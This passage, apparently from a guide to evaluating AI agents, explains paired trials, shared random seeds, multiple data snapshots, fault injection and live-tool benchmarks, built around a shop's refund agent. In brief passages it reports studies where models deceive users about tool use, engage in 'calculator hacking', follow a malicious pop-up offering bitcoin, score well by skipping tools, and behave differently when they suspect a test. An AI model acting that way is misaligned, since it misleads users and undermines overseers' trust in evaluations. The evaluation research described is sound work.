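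The ICC of one agent is also a poor guide to how many trials a comparison needs, because pairing removes most of the variation between tasks but none of the variation between trials. In the shop's example, variation between tasks makes up only 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.24), or 9%, of the variance in the difference between A and B. Repeating trials is therefore much more useful for comparing the agents than you would expect from one agent's ICC of 0.52.

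### Why the best run is not a fair score

Some teams run an agent several times and report only the highest score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will on average be 1.7 points above the agent's true mean, and the best of ten 2.3 points above it. A team that compares its best of ten with a rival's single run would lead by 2.3 points on average even if the agents were identical. Jarmak recommends publishing every run's score together with the mean and standard deviation.

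The same bias arises when a developer tries many versions of a harness on the test tasks and keeps the best one. If ten versions are all exactly as good as the old one, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring its performance on another.

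Reporting pass@5 is legitimate when users can also make five attempts, but the other agent then needs five attempts too.

### Sharing random numbers between the arms

Exposing both agents to the same chance events also reduces noise. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. The shop can use one seed to generate the customer's other orders, decide when the lookup tool times out, and set the simulated customer's random choices. It then uses that seed for both agents in a matching pair of trials.

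Suppose the lookup tool times out with half of the seeds, and on one task each agent succeeds 90% of the time without a timeout and 50% with one. If the agents get separate seeds, the variance of the difference in one pair of trials is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. With a shared seed, it is 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34, because either both agents face the timeout or neither does. The shop can reach the same precision with 19% fewer trials by sharing seeds. If the agents' results are unrelated, a shared seed makes no difference, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* notes. If events that help one agent tend to hurt the other, sharing a seed increases the variance.

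The random numbers also have to stay aligned between the two agents' runs. If every part of the environment draws from one generator, a single extra lookup by A uses up a number, and the runs get different numbers from then on. To avoid this, the environment can compute each number from the seed, the name of the tool and the number of times the agent has called it. A's second refund call then gets the same fault as B's, whatever else the agents have done. Each task should have its own seeds, because a seed shared by all tasks could raise or lower many results together.

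The randomness in a model's own token sampling is much harder to share between agents. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a method in which different models sample tokens using the same source of randomness. On several benchmark datasets, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same conclusions.

For agents, the benefit probably disappears early in a trial. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, even two trials of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Once A is reading the refund policy and B is writing to the customer, the same random number is used to pick each agent's token 500 from unrelated sets of likely words.

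Studies that share only the environment's seeds between arms should describe the remaining noise accurately. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a study of simulated traders, reports its results as differences under matched settings with sampling noise, not as exact comparisons from a common history. Its seed fixed the starting conditions and the order of actions but not the models' outputs, so the arms could reach different states even before the event under study.

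The shop should use many seeds and give each one to both agents. Jarmak cites research by Bouthillier and colleagues in which varying many sources of randomness and averaging the results came close to the ideal procedure with about 1/51 of the computation.

### Testing on several snapshots

A snapshot also captures only one of many possible sets of conditions. If the shop tests both agents on its database from 14 March, even a very precise result applies only to that snapshot. B may do well because few customers had several open orders that week, and lose its advantage after the December sales. Running more trials or adding more tasks on the same data can't reveal this.

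Suppose the shop repeats the test on five snapshots, each with its own date, orders and customers. B leads by 6, 1, 4, −2 and 6 points. The first result has a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2 to 10, so B seems clearly better on that snapshot. To draw a conclusion about the shop's work in general, the tester should treat the five differences as five observations. Their mean is 3 points and their standard deviation is 3.5, so the standard error is 3.5/√5, or about 1.5 points. With only five observations, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, from about −1.3 to 7.3. B is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence is much weaker than the first snapshot suggested.

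Using several snapshots need not require more trials. If the shop can afford four trials per task, it can run each of them on a different snapshot instead of running all four on one. Let τ be the standard deviation of B's true advantage from one snapshot to another, and *S* the number of snapshots. If a snapshot shifts the difference by about the same amount on every task, then approximately

total variance = τ²/*S* + Var(*D*)

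With τ = 2 points and the earlier standard error of 2.0, the total standard error is 2.9 points for one snapshot and 2.3 for four. Both agents must run on every snapshot, or differences between the snapshots will look like differences between the agents. However, four trials under different conditions no longer measure how consistently an agent behaves when nothing changes.

How widely the conclusion applies depends on the choice of snapshots. The shop could pick random dates from the past year, or make sure to include a sale, a holiday and a quiet week. For generated websites, a tester can easily create new products and messages by changing the world seed. This doesn't change the page design, so the tester also needs design variants, because agents in the *TIMEWARP* tests scored very differently on different designs of the same site. For research agents, a tester can save copies of the document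 collection in several different months and try more than one retriever, because a better retriever changed the ranking of models in *BrowseComp-Plus*.

The tester should set the selection rule before seeing any results and withhold some snapshots from the developers. If B's developers have adjusted its prompts using the March database, its lead there may partly reflect those adjustments. A snapshot that neither team has used gives a fairer comparison.

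## What controlled tests miss about live use

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's result holds in real use. Internal validity is the degree to which a measured difference comes from what the tester meant to compare. Resets, recordings and fixed seeds improve internal validity. If agent B beats agent A on the shop's frozen database, the shop can be fairly sure that the agents caused the difference, but less sure that B will do better next Monday, when the courier's service is slow and a colleague has just renamed a field in the order system.

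### What a clean environment leaves out

A difficulty affects all agents alike if none of them can do anything about it. If the refund service is down all day, agents A and B both fail every task that needs it. Their scores fall by about the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change only if the agents handle the difficulty differently and the leader's extra loss is larger than its lead.

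| Missing difficulty | The order probably stays the same if | The order can reverse if |
|---|---|---|
| Slow responses | Both agents wait, and there is no deadline | One gives up or runs out of time |
| Partial responses | The missing data makes the task impossible | One notices that a list is incomplete |
| Rate limits | Both make similar numbers of calls | One makes many more calls |
| Changed interfaces | Both read the tool's current description | One relies on the old format |
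| Stale data | Nothing in the reply reveals its age | One checks the date and the other doesn't |
| Interruptions | The new event has no bearing on the task | One overlooks a message that changes the task |
| Unexpected page content | Both close the pop-up | One follows its instructions |

Researchers have studied some of these difficulties much more than others. The clearest reversal came in the timed scenarios of Froger and colleagues, where GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet when the models' response time was excluded but lost when it was included.

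### Live websites and live tools

By early 2025, some developers reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark with tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each trial. Four agents completed 28% to 31% of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%.

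WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live sites, so frozen pages can't explain the gap between their scores. One cause is that WebVoyager's tasks are easier. A simple agent that sent one query to Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's grading was also lenient, because its model judge often accepted false statements in the agents' final messages. How well a benchmark reflects live use therefore depends on its tasks and grader as well as its environment.

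Scores on WebVoyager, the easier benchmark, also hid a difference between agents. The developers of Operator and Browser Use, an open-source agent, had both reported close to 90% on it, yet the two agents were 31 points apart on Online-Mind2Web. The developers may have used other settings in their own tests, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference.

Online-Mind2Web is not fully realistic either. Xue and colleagues left out websites whose bot protection stops agents, and they told the agents not to use Google, although a real user would probably let them.

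Live scores are also hard to compare over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested 22 combinations of model and harness on Online-Mind2Web, and the best scored 42.3%. This is well below Operator's result, but the agents were different and the websites may have changed. Nobody can restore the early 2025 versions of those websites to measure how much any changes affected the scores.

Designers of live-tool benchmarks must similarly choose what to include. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. For *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 5,588 configurations of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. They removed all servers that needed an access key or were low quality, then packaged the remaining 70, with 527 tools, so that other teams could install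 the same set.

This makes the benchmark easy to run but excludes most tools that require an account, such as a shop's order system, so an agent is unlikely to meet an expired password or a per-customer limit on calls. But the agent does have to find the right tool, a difficulty that small sets of mocks remove. Mo and colleagues attribute nearly half of all failures to this difficulty.

Some of the tools return live news, prices or weather, so the 95 tasks have no fixed answer key. A model judges each trial against a list of key points, and its judgments matched human ones about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 79% of tasks, while most of the 12 models scored between 30% and 50%. That lead is large enough to be convincing, but identical runs of one agent on this benchmark have differed by almost 19 points, which casts doubt on many of the smaller leads.

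### When calls fail

Fault injection, or causing failures on purpose, lets testers study live conditions without waiting for something to break. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between browser agents and their websites. To imitate a network error, the program delayed the page by ten seconds and then showed an error message. They tested one agent per benchmark, all based on GPT-4o. One of the benchmarks, REAL, has 112 tasks on replicas of popular websites.

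| Benchmark | No fault (%) | Server error (%) | Network error (%) | Network error, with advice to refresh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |

On WebVoyager, telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error removed nearly all the damage. A harness that already includes this instruction could therefore score much higher than an equally capable one without it on a bad network, but the same on a perfect one. The instruction helped less on WebArena and not at all on REAL.

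The harness also affected how well agents handled slow pages. When Kara and colleagues delayed the scripts that make a page work, agents using one browser-control program got worse after a five-second delay, while those using another got worse only after thirty seconds. The agents usually closed harmless pop-ups, but when a pop-up offered free bitcoin, the three models tested clicked on it in 87% to 98% of tasks. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

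*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its faults on problems people had reported in 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, using a model to classify the failures. About 71% of the resulting faults were explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed replies, and 10% delays or missing replies. In 91% of cases, the fault would continue until somebody repaired the tool.

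They then tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses on 25 tasks. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. This is a stress test rather than a forecast, because people rarely report faults that disappear by themselves, and the reports show which faults occur but not how often calls fail.

The larger model finished 91.1% of trials with faults and the smaller one finished 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger model's finished answers were better. When unfinished trials count as zero, it averaged about 3.4 and the smaller model about 3.1. The larger model also scored higher without faults.

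Differences between harnesses may matter more. One harness encountered an average of 8.6 faults per trial, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 for the other two, mainly because it made more tool calls. It also lost more points than the harness with 2.3 faults, though the difference was barely statistically significant. An agent that checks its work with extra lookups could also encounter more faults, and so lose the advantage those checks gave it when the tools worked perfectly.

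An agent can also score well by ignoring the tools. In one trial, an agent converted units from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. Iannillo and colleagues found such answers in 27 of 450 trials with faults and 21 of 450 without. Anyone comparing agents under faults should therefore check that an agent that appears robust used its tools.

Rabanser and colleagues found much smaller effects. They made 20% of calls fail for 15 models, and most kept nearly all of their original success rate. Most also coped well with renamed fields and changed date formats. The models differed far more in how they handled rephrased instructions. Iannillo and colleagues most likely found larger effects because retrying couldn't fix the permanent faults they used. They also tested smaller models and scored quality out of ten, which picks up losses that a pass-or-fail result misses.

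The evidence on rate limits is thin. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, reports that rate limits reduced success more than timeouts or partial responses did, and that the success rate was 2.5 points lower under rate limits than under a mixture of faults. But each type of fault had only 80 trials, so the 2.5-point difference amounts to two trials.

### When a reply is wrong but looks right

Agents notice error messages much more often than false values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, injecting one fault per trial. The tool either failed openly, by timing out, disappearing or rejecting a parameter name, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in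 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

Instructing two Claude models to check every result made no measurable difference. Reasoning models recovered about as often as ordinary models from the same families, although they noticed fewer problems and changed their next action more often.

Kraishan's results also show why a fault test needs clean trials for comparison. Two clean trials reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% match between timeout trials and clean ones is little evidence of damage. Of the four faults, only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

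In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded a clean trial, then replayed it with one tool response changed. They used 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. An agent passes if it handles the fault properly, for example by reporting a timeout instead of inventing a result. The table groups the faults by kind, with 40 scenarios in each. Gemini had the same results in two harnesses.

| Agent | Errors and changed interfaces | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data | Malicious or false content |
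|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 |

The first three agents would score the same on a test with only explicit errors, although they handle bad data very differently. In one scenario, a tool returned India's 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion when asked for the current population. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five configurations presented the figure as current.

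Which of two agents does better may depend on the type of fault. GPT-4.1 mini passed all ten timeout scenarios, while Llama passed three. With contradictory data, Llama passed seven and GPT-4.1 mini passed three. The second difference could be due to chance, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the contradictory-data scenarios themselves, so these results suggest a reversal but don't prove it.

Remedies also work only for particular faults. Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but its score on stale data stayed at three or four. Retrying doesn't help if the tool keeps returning the same outdated value.

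### How ten per cent of failing calls can reverse a ranking

Suppose a refund takes four tool calls. With perfect tools, agent A completes 90% of tasks and agent B 84%. A treats a failed call as the end of the task, while B tries each failed call once more. Every attempt fails with probability *f*, independently of the others. A then needs four successes in a row, and B fails on a call only if both attempts fail:

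A's success rate = 0.90 × (1 − *f*)⁴

B's success rate = 0.84 × (1 − *f*²)⁴

| Share of calls that fail | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| 1% | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| 2% | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 73.3 | 83.2 |
| 10% | 59.0 | 80.7 |

A leads B by 6 points when every tool call succeeds but trails by almost 22 when 10% of calls fail. B overtakes A at a failure rate of about 1.7%, so B could be the better choice even with a fairly reliable service.

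The result also depends on how long faults last. If the refund tool is down for the whole of one trial in ten and works perfectly otherwise, B's retries don't help. A completes 81.0% of tasks and B 75.6%, so A is ahead again. A test that injects only brief faults would favour B instead.

Retrying can also do harm. If the refund tool records a refund but times out before replying, B may refund the customer twice. A mock that always fails before changing the database would not reveal this, so the tester should inject timeouts both before and after the change.

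### From tests to deployment

None of these studies directly checks ecological validity by testing agents on a frozen benchmark and then counting how many real tasks they complete after release. The nearest evidence for websites is WebHarbor's comparison of copied sites with the originals, in which four models ranked in the same order on both, but the gaps between them changed. *AlphaEval* (2026) makes its tasks more realistic by building them from companies' actual requirements. The best configuration averaged 64.41 on its 94 tasks, but this doesn't show how the agents would do in those companies' live systems.

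OpenAI researchers have compared predictions of a model's behaviour with its behaviour after release, though they studied misbehaviour and not task success. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave an unreleased model the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had it write the next reply. They measured how often it misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the release, they applied the same measurements to real traffic.

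For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted an increase or decrease 92% of the time. An older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same types. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model gave a better estimate than the simulation for 9 of 20 types.

The largest error shows how much the environment matters. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour called calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the released model on its own real conversations in the simulated environment. Most of the large errors remained, so outdated conversations were not the main cause. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.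 Tools that depend on outside data were especially hard to reproduce.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. Williams and colleagues found signs that models thought they were being tested about as often in their simulations as in real traffic, and far more often in traditional tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by an unusual task, which would also arise in real use, from suspicion caused by an artificial environment, such as one with a customer called "Test User 1". These sources deal mainly with safety tests, and the effect on an ordinary refund may be small.

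### Adding realism without losing control

Seeded fault injection is probably the most useful addition for a team that already has mocks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a typical schedule. It sets the chance of a fault at each tool step to between 0% and 50%, and computes each fault from the task, the method, the trial, the step and similar details. Longer tasks therefore meet more faults. At 10% per step, the chance of at least one fault is 10% for a one-step task and 65% for a ten-step task. Because the calculation includes the method, two agents can get different faults at the same step. A tester who wants matching faults can leave the method out.

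The shop should take failure rates and fault durations from its own logs. It should also test at several rates, because a single rate chosen for convenience could decide which agent wins, as the example with A and B shows. Fault injection also covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

Randomised worlds vary the conditions more widely. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks with settings that let a tester rename fields, reorder replies or change the failure rate. Froger and colleagues added failed calls, changed tool definitions and irrelevant events such as spam to 160 of their smartphone scenarios. They needed no new answer keys, because the grader checks only the agent's changes to the data. Running each scenario with and without the additions directly measures their effect. But all the generated worlds share their designer's assumptions. For example, if the designer assumes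 that couriers always report a delivery date, no random seed will produce an order without one.

Scheduled refreshes keep a test current but make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, which helps, but that similarity is hard to guarantee. The shop could refresh its snapshot every three months and run both agents on the old and new versions each time, to learn how much of any difference in scores came from the refresh.

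Running a small live test alongside a large frozen one combines their strengths. The shop could create 40 pairs of matching orders in test accounts, then have A handle one order in each pair and B the other, using the real tools. With the variances from the earlier comparison, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, compared with 2 for the frozen test of 200 tasks with four trials each.

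The live test is therefore too small to confirm B's 5-point lead, but it can reveal a serious problem. If B trails by 20 points with the real tools, the 95% interval runs from about −36 to −4, and the shop should find out why before switching. It can then add the cause to the frozen test, for example as a new fault or a corrected mock. The shop should keep monitoring B after the switch. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar combination of offline tests during development and online evaluation afterwards.

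Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging agent configurations by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks inside and outside the original test conditions. The shop could use the same calculation to check whether its frozen test predicts how agents rank on live tools. It would need results from many agents, because a handful can easily fall into the same order by chance.

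### What artificial tests do well

Researchers can still answer a narrow question precisely with an unrealistic test. Mazumder and Lia could attribute a failure to stale data because they changed only one response in a recorded trial. On a live system, the same wrong answer could come from the data, the network or the customer's wording.

Artificial tests are also better for finding rare, serious failures. Even at 35.2 cases per 100,000, a tester would need about 8,500 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case of calculator hacking. The tester can find it much sooner with a test designed to provoke it, though such a test gives little information about how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues still consider these tests crucial for finding such failures.

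A frozen test is particularly good at detecting regressions. Suppose the refund agent scores about 84% on the same 200 tasks every week, then 70% after an engineer rewrites its prompt. Both figures may differ from its success rate with real customers, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation, and only the prompt changed. With live tools, the engineer would first have to rule out a slow courier service or an unusually busy week as the cause.
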